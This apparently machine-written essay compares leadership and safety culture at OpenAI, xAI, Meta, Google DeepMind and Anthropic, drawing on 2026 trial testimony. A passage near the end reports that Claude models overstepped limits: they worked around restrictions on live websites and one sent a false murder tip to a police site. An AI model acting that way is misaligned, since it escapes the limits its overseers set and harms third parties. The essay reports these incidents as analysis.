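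Musk also attracted staff. Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk is a ‘jerk’ but was a ‘talent magnet’ for OpenAI* that Altman, speaking in 2023 before the lawsuit, called Musk a "jerk" but a "talent magnet" for the young company. The compliment is more believable because Musk had already founded a rival, which gave Altman little reason to be generous. At the trial, Brockman agreed that Musk had helped persuade some employees to join, according to Slashdot's *Brockman Rebuts Musk's Take On Startup's History, Recounts Secret Work For Tesla*. Musk may therefore have made recruiting easier at first and harder later, but nobody at the trial gave figures for either effect.

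### Musk's temper and a safety objection

Musk testified in late April, before Brockman and Altman described the layoffs, so his account of his management was not a reply to theirs. He said he never loses his temper, and then raised his voice at OpenAI's lawyer, according to the Ars Technica article *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*. He admitted that he sometimes uses strong language at work.

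His old emails show more clearly what he wanted. In December 2016 he worried that OpenAI had less sense of urgency because it was a non-profit. In January 2018 he told his co-founders that he respected their abilities but was unhappy with how they had managed things, and that without drastic action OpenAI would certainly fail against Google. Someone who believed this might well think it irresponsible to keep paying researchers who produced little.

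Brockman testified that Musk called a forerunner of ChatGPT "stupid" and told its developers that "kids on the internet" could do better, according to Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026). He also said Musk's comments on an early project, possibly in the same episode, crushed an engineer so badly that he "almost left the field".

This is the trial's best illustration of Altman's point about giving people time to pursue an idea. Musk judged an early language model by what it could do that day, and work of that kind later made OpenAI famous. His contempt may have delayed the project or driven away some staff, but OpenAI kept developing language models, and the engineer apparently stayed in the field.

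The clearest clash over safety came in 2018, when Musk explained his departure to 50 or 60 employees at a meeting. According to Local News Matters, he said that Tesla would be competing with OpenAI for engineers, and that he wanted to move faster than OpenAI towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. Several safety staff asked what would happen if he started a race. Achiam, then a safety researcher, told him that racing to build AGI was unsafe when so much about it was unknown. Achiam testified that Musk "snapped and called me a jackass".

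At the next staff meeting, his colleagues gave him a small trophy with a golden jackass on it and the inscription "Never stop being a jackass for safety." Lopatto and Field report that Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, presented it.

Musk denied calling anyone a jackass, though he said he might have told someone not to be one. Achiam has a financial reason to support OpenAI, since he has sold more than $10 million of its stock and still holds more. But his colleagues had the trophy made before the lawsuit, and dozens of people had heard the exchange, so Musk very probably did insult him. Musk also feared what would happen if DeepMind built AGI first and thought a strong competitor would reduce the danger, so the insult doesn't mean he was indifferent to safety.

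It is less clear that the insult made people at OpenAI more cautious about speaking. Achiam kept his job and his colleagues celebrated him, but by then Musk was leaving and could no longer have anyone there fired. Employees might have been quieter while he was paying most of the bills and asking for lists of their contributions.

### The case against Altman

Former colleagues also accused Altman of damaging OpenAI's culture by deceiving people rather than frightening them. The accusation most relevant to safety came from Mira Murati, who said Altman had wrongly told her that the lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that jurors heard this in a video deposition on 6 May. According to the fact-checking site Lenz, Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's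 general counsel.

Murati then made sure the board reviewed the model anyway, according to TokenFeed's summary of The Verge's report. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked an expert witness to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, without a safety review, but a lawyer's assumption is not evidence. If Murati's account is right and this was the same model, Altman's statement did not ultimately change the safety decision.

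The review would then have depended on one executive doubting her boss and being senior enough to question the general counsel. A junior engineer who heard the same assurance would probably have believed it. Altman may have misunderstood the lawyers. His messages with them from that week would be better evidence of what he knew than anyone's memory.

Sutskever, who had been a director as well as chief scientist, testified on 11 May that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, and that the pattern included "undermining and pitting executives against one another". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) adds that he put the evidence in a 52-page document at the board's request.

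Two other former directors supported him. Helen Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. In a recorded deposition, Tasha McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" stemming from Altman's conduct, and of doubts about whether the board could trust what he told it. She also said the board had been hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty. This claim closely resembles Altman's charge that Musk's conduct had spread through the organisation. McCauley's evidence about the culture was second-hand, since she was repeating what others had told the board.

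These witnesses were not independent of one another. Sutskever had talked with Murati "for a long time" about removing Altman, and he wrote his document for a board that included Toner and McCauley. If he had misjudged an episode, the others might have repeated his mistake in good faith. Their testimony is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if each of them had separately caught Altman in a different lie.

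An email that Brockman and Sutskever wrote in September 2017, during the negotiations over OpenAI's future, provides better support because it predates the board's action by six years. They told Altman that they had not been able to "fully trust your judgements". They said they did not understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive, and noted that his stated reasons had changed. They also warned Musk that his plan could leave him with "unilateral absolute control" of AGI. Brockman is now Altman's closest ally, so he can hardly have written the email to help Musk's lawsuit. However, the email concerned a negotiation, not a safety review.

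### The safety teams

Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness, testified that OpenAI had gradually become less focused on research and more focused on products during her years there. In 2024 it dissolved her team, which prepared for the risks of AGI, and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI under human control. The company offered people in both teams the chance to find other jobs there, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue the work she cared about, and left.

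Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, replied that other teams had taken over some of that research. He said that about 200 people at the company worked on safety, and that his committee had twice formally asked for a model release to be delayed.

Campbell and Kolter could both be right, because a company can close a team that studies distant dangers while hiring many people to test next month's product. The figure of 200 would be more informative alongside the 2023 figure and the size of the whole company. The two requests for delay are more useful evidence, because they concern safety decisions rather than job titles. They show that somebody at Altman's OpenAI could at least ask for more time. It would help to know what the committee had found and how long each delay lasted.

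Campbell's testimony also provides little evidence about Altman's leadership style. A courteous chief executive might have closed the same teams to spend the money on products. Several other safety researchers left in and after 2024, and their statements on leaving are better evidence of their reasons.

### Dismissal and return

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, announcing that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications". Field's *Mira Murati's deposition reveals new details about Sam Altman's ouster from OpenAI* compares that statement with the evidence from the trial. The directors' testimony in 2026 matches the reason they gave publicly in 2023, so they did not invent it to help Musk.

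Employees protested, and Altman was back five days later. During the protest, Murati posted that OpenAI was "nothing without its people" (Fortune, 2023). The protest was strong evidence that the staff wanted him, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that most of them found the culture toxic. But many employees owned shares in a company that seemed about to collapse, and they had probably not seen Sutskever's 52 pages. McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been an "evil coup".

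Murati, one of Altman's main accusers, also supported his return. She thought OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. This is compatible with her accusations, since a person can believe both that a chief executive lies and that the company won't survive without him. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and still stood by his part in it at the trial, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

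The Mendocino Voice reports that Altman would return only if the old board left and its replacement was stable and "would work with me". Toner and McCauley, two of the directors who had removed him, lost their seats within days. Campbell testified that the new directors worried her because they lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. Whether or not the accusations were true, a later director with similar doubts about a chief executive would have reason to fear losing their seat for acting on them.

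On the stand, Altman denied that the board had dismissed him for lying and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Ruwitch reports that when Molo asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not. Molo then listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley and asked whether he agreed with them. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it. He also said he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson.

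These are general answers to specific accusations. Almost anybody would admit to having told a lie, and the admission has no bearing on what he told Murati about the lawyers. His explanation of the dismissal is stronger, because a board and a chief executive can lose confidence in each other without either being dishonest. But it does not account well for the accusation from Murati, who worked with him every day and wasn't on the board.

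Molo also pointed out that Altman is now chief executive of both OpenAI's business and the foundation that oversees it. He asked whether Altman could fire himself. Altman eventually replied that he had "no present intent of doing so".

### The verdict

On 18 May the nine jurors unanimously found for OpenAI after less than two hours. They decided only that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, according to Fortune (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the case the same day. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported.

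The verdict therefore settled none of the factual disputes about how either man ran OpenAI. The judge had said before the trial that the case was partly about whether jurors would believe the witnesses, according to The Verge (2026), but because of the deadline, the jurors never had to decide that. They could have believed everything Murati said about Altman, or none of it, and reached the same result. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that OpenAI had also argued in its defence that Musk acted wrongly by hiring away its staff, but the jury did not have to rule on this.

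### Whom to believe

Nearly every witness had something to gain from their testimony, but many also said things that went against their own interests or that evidence from the time supports.

| Witness | Reason for doubt | Reason for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, on Musk | Defendant; runs a rival of xAI | Also called Musk a "critical contributor" |
| Brockman, on Musk | Defendant with a stake of about $30 billion | Gave a specific and fairly small number of layoffs |
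| Achiam, on Musk | Owns a large amount of OpenAI stock | Colleagues marked the event with a trophy in 2018 |
| Musk, on his own management | Suing OpenAI; owns xAI | Emails from 2016 to 2018 show the same worry about Google |
| Murati, on Altman | Now runs another AI company | Supported his return in 2023 |
| Toner and McCauley, on Altman | Voted to dismiss him and lost their seats | The board gave the same reason in 2023 |
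| Sutskever, on Altman | Helped to remove him; the two are now estranged | Owns about $7 billion of OpenAI stock and wrote 52 pages at the time |
| Campbell, on the safety teams | Left after OpenAI closed her team | Kolter did not deny the closures |

Sutskever's testimony deserves particular weight because he criticised the head of a company in which he has a fortune. Brockman's deserves somewhat less, because he wrote in his 2017 journal, quoted by Local News Matters, that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end" if the others started a for-profit company without him. Brockman may still describe Musk accurately, but his word alone doesn't establish how much harm the layoffs did.

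The two sides agree on some points. Musk's emails confirm that he wanted results sooner than his co-founders thought wise, and his denial about the "jackass" remark does not rule out a sharp exchange. As for Altman, Brockman's 2017 complaint was a milder version of what Murati and Sutskever said in 2026.

The accusations against Altman are better documented than the account of Musk's ranking. Sutskever compiled his evidence while the events were recent, and the board published its reason when it acted. This makes it very likely that senior colleagues sincerely distrusted Altman by late 2023, but it does not prove each lie they accused him of. The layoffs probably happened too, since two men described them under oath and one gave a number, but both men had the same lawyers and the same interest in the case.

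Neither set of accusations comes with a fair comparison. To learn how the ranking affected OpenAI, researchers would want to compare its resignations and rejected job offers before and after the layoffs, or compare OpenAI with a similar laboratory of the same period that dismissed nobody. Altman pointed to the research OpenAI "went on to successfully do", but it did most of that work later, with billions of dollars from Microsoft. xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, is only a rough comparison because he built it in a very different market.

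One of OpenAI's early successes also doesn't fit Altman's description of research well. In August 2017, while Musk was still on the board, OpenAI's software beat leading human players at a restricted version of the video game Dota 2. Brockman testified that the team doubled its computing power every week and the software got twice as good each time. A researcher on that project could have shown good results at almost any review. The engineer who nearly left the field was probably working on something slower, so judging both by the same rule would have been unfair to him.

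The case against Altman doesn't compare him with other chief executives. Someone who spent a year collecting evidence against the head of any large technology company would probably fill many pages, so Sutskever's 52 pages about Altman could reflect either unusual dishonesty by Altman or unusual diligence by Sutskever. The safety board incident is stronger evidence than the document's length, because few chief executives have probably told a colleague, falsely, that a dangerous product had legal clearance.

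If the accusations are true, Musk and Altman harmed candour in different ways. People who expect Musk to insult them may keep objections to themselves, while people whom Altman has falsely reassured may feel free to object but see nothing to object to. A survey of psychological safety would probably detect the first problem but miss the second, because an engineer who believes the lawyers have approved a launch has no reason to feel afraid.

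Achiam objected to Musk anyway, and Murati checked the assurance she was given. The court heard about both incidents partly because these people resisted a leader's behaviour. An employee who said nothing to Musk in 2017 would have had no exchange to describe, and an executive who believed a false assurance might still not know it was false.

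## Company histories compared: xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Musk was rarely at OpenAI, but he has run xAI since he founded it in 2023. If Altman is right about the damage Musk's leadership does, it should be easier to see at xAI. Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic offer only a rough comparison, because the four companies also differ in money, computing power, strategy and the kind of people they attract.

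### xAI under Musk

In September 2025 Musk gave everyone at xAI 48 hours to send him a page on what they had done in the past four weeks and what they would do in the next four. The week before, xAI had cut more than 500 people who labelled data for its chatbot, Grok, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Ruthless 48-Hour Ultimatum to xAI Employees*. xAI's leaders told staff that the layoffs were over, then dismissed more people a few hours later.

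In March 2026 Musk reportedly sent executives from his companies Tesla and SpaceX to audit xAI's teams and find underperformers. The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again* adds that insiders blamed burnout and Musk's management style for xAI's loss of staff. The reporting doesn't describe fixed grades or a quota, so it isn't evidence of forced ranking, but the practices it describes resemble the constant demand for results that Altman complained about.

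Four weeks is a short time to prove a new idea, and Manso's model predicts that people who fear dismissal within that time will stick to familiar methods. One former employee described this at xAI. "If something hasn't been done before we're not going to do it," he told Field (2026), in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* Another said that xAI worked very fast but never got a clear step ahead of OpenAI or Anthropic. However, xAI started years behind both, and a latecomer has good reason to copy what works even if its boss is patient.

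All eleven of Musk's co-founders had left xAI by the end of March 2026. Their known reasons differ. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Kyle Kosic went to OpenAI, Igor Babuschkin started a venture capital firm and Greg Yang left because of his health. Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety, reportedly resigned amid tensions over demands for better models. Toby Pohlen left a few weeks after taking charge of Macrohard, a project to build an AI agent that could do any office job, and xAI reportedly paused the project.

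Musk presented the exits as part of a plan. He told staff that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*). He also wrote that xAI had parted with some people to "improve speed of execution" (quoted in The Decoder, *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*). eWeek's *Elon Musk Rebuilding xAI Amid High Employee Turnover, Founder Departures* attributes the turnover to very heavy workloads, compulsory office attendance and generous offers from rivals. People may have left for different reasons.

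The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) argues that the trouble must have been organisational. SpaceX had just bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion, so the company was not short of money. But that valuation also made it easier for the founders to leave. Field points out that the merger gave employees with shares more money to fund their own ideas, and several did start companies. Many founders also leave after a merger, when their company becomes part of another.

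Still, companies rarely lose every co-founder in under three years. More than 50 other researchers and engineers who worked on Grok left after the merger, according to The Information. That figure combines layoffs, firings and resignations, so we can't tell from it how many Musk wanted to keep. By November he clearly no longer wanted most of the people behind Grok Imagine, the image and video generator. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reports that about 60 of them were laid off within a week.

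### Grok's decline and recovery

In March 2026 Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. He also admitted that Grok was behind in coding. According to *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026), xAI's own staff often used Anthropic's model, Claude, to write code.

Grok then improved quickly. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) scored the new model at 61 on an index that combines many tests of ability, up from 38 for Grok 4.3. Only two models, both from Anthropic, scored higher, at 63 and 62. The last of the co-founders had left less than five months earlier.

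This doesn't easily fit a simple story in which Musk drove out the talent and ruined the models. Perhaps the rebuilding worked, but he also spent an enormous amount of money. In April, SpaceX formed a partnership with Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, and in August it bought the company for $60 billion. Pearl reports that Musk told Cursor's staff that month that xAI had "fallen behind" and that he wasn't used to losing.

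The recovery may also have been brief. Artificial Analysis made its index harder in October. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI then held the top five places, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and no version of Grok was in the top six (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

A shortage of computing power doesn't obviously explain xAI's problems. Its first supercomputer, Colossus 1, has about 220,000 of the chips that companies use to train AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Grok had too few users to use its full capacity, and in May Musk leased the whole machine to Anthropic. xAI kept a newer supercomputer, Colossus 2. However, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, Colossus 1's mix of chip types made it badly suited to training Grok. xAI may therefore have had plenty of chips in early 2026 but too few that worked well together.

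### The decisions behind Grok's safety failures

In February 2025 users noticed that someone had changed Grok's standing instructions to suppress claims that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Babuschkin, then xAI's chief engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. He said the company reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out and that Musk "was not involved at any point", according to Fortune (2025). If his account is right, one employee could change what Grok told the public, and no colleague caught the change before users did.

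That July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages on X, the social network Musk had merged with xAI. xAI released Grok 4 the same month without publishing any safety tests. Fortune (2025) noted that this was odd for Musk, who had been calling AI an existential threat since 2014.

Reporters have traced the decisions behind the next failure in much more detail. In late December 2025, people on X began asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and it usually complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

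*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, describes what happened at the company beforehand. Musk left his government role in May 2025 and began spending much of his time at xAI, where he promoted a new measure of success, "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to Grok. xAI had told several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to make it, but it had dropped that rule by the summer. For most of the year, its AI safety team had two or three members, compared with dozens at OpenAI. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images of children and celebrities. xAI nonetheless gave every X account an image-editing tool in December.

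In the weeks before the scandal, Musk told a staff meeting he was unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image generator. Gold reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’* that three people who had worked on safety announced around the same time that they were leaving. They may have left for other reasons, but xAI lost them at a time when it needed safety staff.

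This case comes closest, in the public evidence on these four companies, to tracing a harm to a leader's priorities. It also fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, since xAI could measure users' time by the second but could not easily measure a scandal it had avoided. Musk's policy succeeded by its own measure, as Grok's daily downloads were 72% higher in the first weeks of January than in December.

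However, performance ranking had little to do with the choice of target. A leader who never dismissed anyone could have chosen the same one, and a small company trying to catch up with ChatGPT had a commercial reason to offer what its rivals refused to. Most of the sources are also anonymous former employees, although Siddiqui and colleagues obtained documents that support parts of their account.

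A lawsuit against xAI and SpaceX casts some doubt on Musk's personal responsibility. Devin Kim, a former engineering leader at xAI, alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Ba ignored Musk's directions and fired Kim just before he was due to give a presentation on safety (*xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, Claims Journal, 2026). This contradicts one of Field's sources, who said Musk actively wanted the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety as censorship. Both accounts could be accurate if Musk worried about AI escaping control but not about offensive pictures.

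Musk's defence is that "everyone's job is safety", as quoted in Moth's blog post *Half of xAI's Co-Founders Are Gone. The Safety Team Went With Them*. He is partly right, since a safety team without power achieves little, but Kroll and colleagues' remedy was to give the team power. After the scandal, xAI advertised for more safety staff.

### Meta's dismissals and its new AI group

Zuckerberg wrote the first version of Facebook himself and has run the company ever since. In *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?*, Orosz (2026) writes that Meta judged engineers by their individual impact for two decades. In 2022 he found that this led some of them to pursue short-term, measurable wins and to assume that teamwork would earn them less. Tournament and multitask theory would both predict this. But Orosz also calls Meta's engineering organisation high-performance and successful throughout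 those years, so any loss of cooperation from the emphasis on individuals did not prevent it from succeeding.

Meta dismissed about 3,700 low performers in one round in early 2025, but it kept rating employees. In May, Business Insider reported that managers of teams of 150 or more were to rate 15% to 20% of staff below expectations at midyear, up from 12% to 15% a year earlier. This is a form of forced distribution, though applying it to large teams avoids much of the unfairness that a quota causes in a team of ten.

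Meta's bigger change in 2025 was to its AI research. Its Llama 4 model, released that April, disappointed many developers. Zuckerberg responded by creating Meta Superintelligence Labs and hiring Alexandr Wang from the data company Scale AI to lead it. Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI research lab, left later that year to start his own company.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has written for years about how companies organise model training, thinks Meta was right to "torch" the old Llama organisation (*RSI's human factors*, 2026). He says the group had a reputation in the industry for political infighting, and that Meta needed drastic change to have any chance of competing again. In his view, how people fit together matters more than how good the best of them are, so it can make sense for a company to give up talented people to escape a bad structure.

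The new group's models, called Muse, have done much better and made Meta competitive again. In October the strongest, Muse Wonder Full, led one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's index, but no Meta model was in the top six overall.

Lambert's own counterexample, Meta, exposes a weakness in his argument that xAI went through "one too many batches of talent turnover without a plan". Both companies removed or lost most of an earlier team and then hired expensively. If Muse had failed, it would be easy to say that Meta had no plan either. Testing the idea would require judging the plans before knowing how the models turned out.

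Money is an obvious alternative explanation for Meta's recovery. The Next Web reports that Meta offered some researchers up to $300 million over four years to stay. With that budget, Meta might have recovered without breaking up the old group, or the infighting might have continued despite the spending. Nothing links Muse to the 3,700 dismissals, which affected the whole company and came months before the new group existed.

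### Meta's cuts in 2026

The rest of Meta has had a miserable year. In January 2026 Zuckerberg and his deputies drew up Project OT, a plan to shrink many teams by 60% and have AI do much of the work. Executives had visited and admired start-ups in Asia that were organised around AI. Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, drawing on a Reuters investigation, writes that Meta planned rounds of cuts for May and November.

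Meta laid off about 10% of its staff on 20 May. Around the same time, it moved 20% to 30% of the engineers on its product and infrastructure teams to labelling data for AI training. The night before the layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for another round in November. Employees were by then in open revolt because they believed the company was training AI to replace them.

These departures were not dismissals for poor performance, so they are poor evidence about ranking and better evidence about what happens when experienced people leave suddenly. Some teams lost 30% to 40% of their members, and some lost the only engineers who understood a crucial system. Orosz connects this period with low morale and a series of outages. In one of them, anyone could take over an Instagram account by asking Meta's AI assistant to change the account's email address. Barack Obama's account was among those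 exposed.

An engineer might have noticed that flaw and been too afraid to mention it, but it is at least as likely that nobody who knew enough to notice it was left. Psychological safety would help only in the first case.

Meta had safety problems before the cuts too. In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal rules that allowed Meta's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. This failure differed from xAI's, where managers went ahead despite warnings from staff.

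### Google DeepMind's departures and its recovery

*As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that DeepMind once boasted that nobody ever left. Demis Hassabis co-founded the laboratory in London and ran it for years after Google bought it. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with his colleague John Jumper for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind had a reputation for being close to the patient laboratory that Altman described.

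Google, DeepMind's parent company, introduced a new system for grading staff in 2022. The Information reported that year that managers were expected to rate about 6% of employees as low performers, up from 2%. It is unclear how strictly Google applies this to DeepMind's researchers, or whether a low rating there often leads to dismissal.

In June 2026 DeepMind lost two of its best-known researchers within 48 hours. Noam Shazeer, who had helped build Google's first chatbot based on a large language model, went to OpenAI, and Jumper went to Anthropic. David Silver, one of the lab's earliest employees, had already left to start a company. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 5% after the news about Shazeer and Jumper.

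Kahn's account suggests that researchers had very different complaints about Google. Shazeer had left once before because he was frustrated by how slowly Google was turning its chatbot into a product, and colleagues believe he wrote an anonymous memo that called the company bureaucratic and too averse to risk. Google got him back in 2024 through a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Jumper is a scientist, and Kahn reports a sense that science had become less of a priority at DeepMind. A laboratory that moved faster might have kept Shazeer and lost Jumper sooner. We would expect such differences if researchers simply choose employers that suit them, in which case no single leadership style would keep them all.

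On 5 August Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations from California and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google announced at almost the same time that Jeff Dean, its long-time chief scientist, was leaving. *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind engineers said power was moving from London to California and the laboratory was losing its independence. Google denied both claims.

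By then Google's next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed three release dates. Three engineers blamed the delays on the company giving too little priority to coding. Nolan's article also describes burnout and a dispute with staff over defence contracts, but the engineers did not blame the delays on those, or on how Google grades people. They may not have seen every cause, and three people are a small sample of a large laboratory. But they were speaking to a reporter who had promised them anonymity, so they could have complained about management as well as strategy.

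Google's next model, Gemini 4 Argon, did well. It scored 50 on the October index, behind five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and led a test of automating office work. Lambert admits he half-believed the common view that Google was doomed without Dean and Shazeer. He now thinks Google's organisation mattered more than its stars, and he is "pretty sure" that public predictions of failure motivated the team.

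That is a guess, and the dates make the result harder to attribute to leadership. Gemini 4's score came less than three months after Hassabis changed roles. Planning and training a model of this size usually takes longer, so much of the work probably happened while he was still in charge. The new structure therefore explains little of the success. The score is also not evidence that losing Shazeer and Jumper was harmless, since they had left only four months earlier and much of their work may be in the model.

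Less is public about how DeepMind makes safety decisions. In 2025 Fortune reported that critics had faulted Google and OpenAI for releasing models before publishing their safety reports. xAI published no safety report for Grok 4. A late report is better than none, but it can't inform the decision to launch.

### Anthropic and the limits of a good reputation

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's direction. All seven were still at Anthropic in 2025. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had been OpenAI's head of research and was the colleague who gave Achiam his golden jackass.

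When Meta was making huge offers to individual researchers in 2025, Amodei told the Big Technology podcast that Anthropic would not match them individually. The company assigns each recruit to a level and does not bargain over it. He thought it unfair to pay someone ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Zuckerberg happened to pick their name. This is close to Lazear's argument for narrowing pay differences where people need to cooperate.

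Someone has to decide who belongs at which level, though, which is a kind of grading. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic also ranks people within a level, or how many it dismisses for poor performance. Amodei was also speaking as an employer who wanted to keep his staff without matching Meta's pay. The policy is easier to defend when the company's shares are rising quickly, because even people on a standard package become rich.

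In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Lambert attributes the success of Anthropic's models to Amodei's early conviction about coding, his fierce competitiveness and a "brilliant, stable organizational structure". Anthropic had no advantage in computing power. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei said in May the company had planned for tenfold growth but grew at an 80-fold rate, which left it short of chips. Because of the shortage, it rented Colossus 1 from Musk.

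Anthropic's founders wanted to build a safer company than the one they had left, and many people in the field think they succeeded. In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, both during tests and while staff were using it. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal tests.

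In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site's filters treated it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

A good culture evidently did not prevent these incidents. Several were possible because Anthropic tested its models with a live internet connection, a technical choice that well-intentioned people can get wrong. Psychological safety helps staff speak up about problems they know of, so it would have shortened the delay over the false tip only if someone had noticed the tip and kept quiet.

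Edmondson's hospital study is a reason not to compare companies by counting such incidents. We know about Anthropic's because the company investigated itself and published the results, and about Grok's because millions of people could see them on X. A company that didn't look for unintended actions or give its models a public account would appear to have the best record.

Lambert thinks more highly of Anthropic's organisation than of its safety. He considers it less safe than OpenAI or Google because it hires people with a narrow range of beliefs, including the belief that Anthropic needs to build the technology first. He says it is "not crazy" to call the company a cult. He cites no incidents to support the ranking, and strong shared beliefs about danger could equally make people more careful. But he has identified a risk that most discussion of psychological safety overlooks, which is that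 people who are free to object won't do so if they all agree.

Pearl reports that Musk told Cursor's staff that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, so SpaceX had to build it before other companies did. Musk and Amodei treat their employees very differently, but both concluded that AI's danger was a reason to build it faster. Anthropic has also lost safety staff. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that researchers resigned from both Anthropic and OpenAI with public warnings in February 2026.

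### Strategy, resources and fit

The companies' strategies explain how their models rank better than anything known about how they grade employees. Anthropic bet on coding early and leads. Google's engineers blamed their delays on neglecting coding. Musk admitted that Grok was behind in coding, and Grok recovered during the partnership with Cursor. Leadership still matters because leaders choose what to work on, but a leader who bullies employees can still be right about the technology.

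Culture may also affect strategy. An engineer at Google who saw the importance of coding in 2024 may have said so and been ignored, or may have kept quiet. It isn't clear from published accounts which happened. If many people did warn Google's leaders, the company's delays would resemble the loss of Columbia more than a simple mistake.

Chips and money also matter, but neither is decisive. xAI had spare chips when it was furthest behind, while Anthropic was ahead despite a shortage. Meta had more money than Anthropic throughout 2025 but worse models. A company may need a minimum of both to compete at all, with other factors determining how well it does above that minimum.

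DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is a useful contrast because it has a relaxed leadership style and far fewer chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that he generally doesn't assign work in advance. Researchers pursue their own ideas and can use the company's computers without asking permission. One of DeepSeek's best-known inventions, a way for a model to keep track of long texts using less memory, began as a young researcher's personal interest, and a team spent several months developing it.

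Liang's account of DeepSeek is a very good example of what Altman means by giving people time. Lambert also suspects that Chinese laboratories keep up with so few resources because they are well organised. Yet DeepSeek's best model scored 32 on the October index, 26 points behind Anthropic's. DeepSeek might do much better with the same number of chips, so we can't infer much about Liang's methods from its position. Liang was also describing his own company, and an employee might describe it differently.

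People also sort themselves between employers. Some of those who left xAI went to Meta, which fires people readily and was in turmoil itself, so they were probably not looking for gentler management. Jumper and two other researchers who had worked on AlphaFold chose Anthropic, whose staff share a mission. If people who enjoy pressure gather at one company and people who dislike it gather at another, each company's culture may suit its staff, and adopting the other's rules would harm either one.

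xAI, Meta and Google lost the most senior people, but each had a competitive model within about a year of its worst departures, faster than most observers expected. This is evidence against predicting a laboratory's future from the famous people who leave it. It is weaker evidence about slow, original research, because a company with money can catch up by copying what others have shown to work, and the loss of new ideas in 2026 might not be noticed until years later.

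| | xAI | Meta | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Musk; demands quick proof of results | Zuckerberg; prizes individual impact | Hassabis until August 2026, then Kavukcuoglu | Amodei; stresses shared mission and equal treatment |
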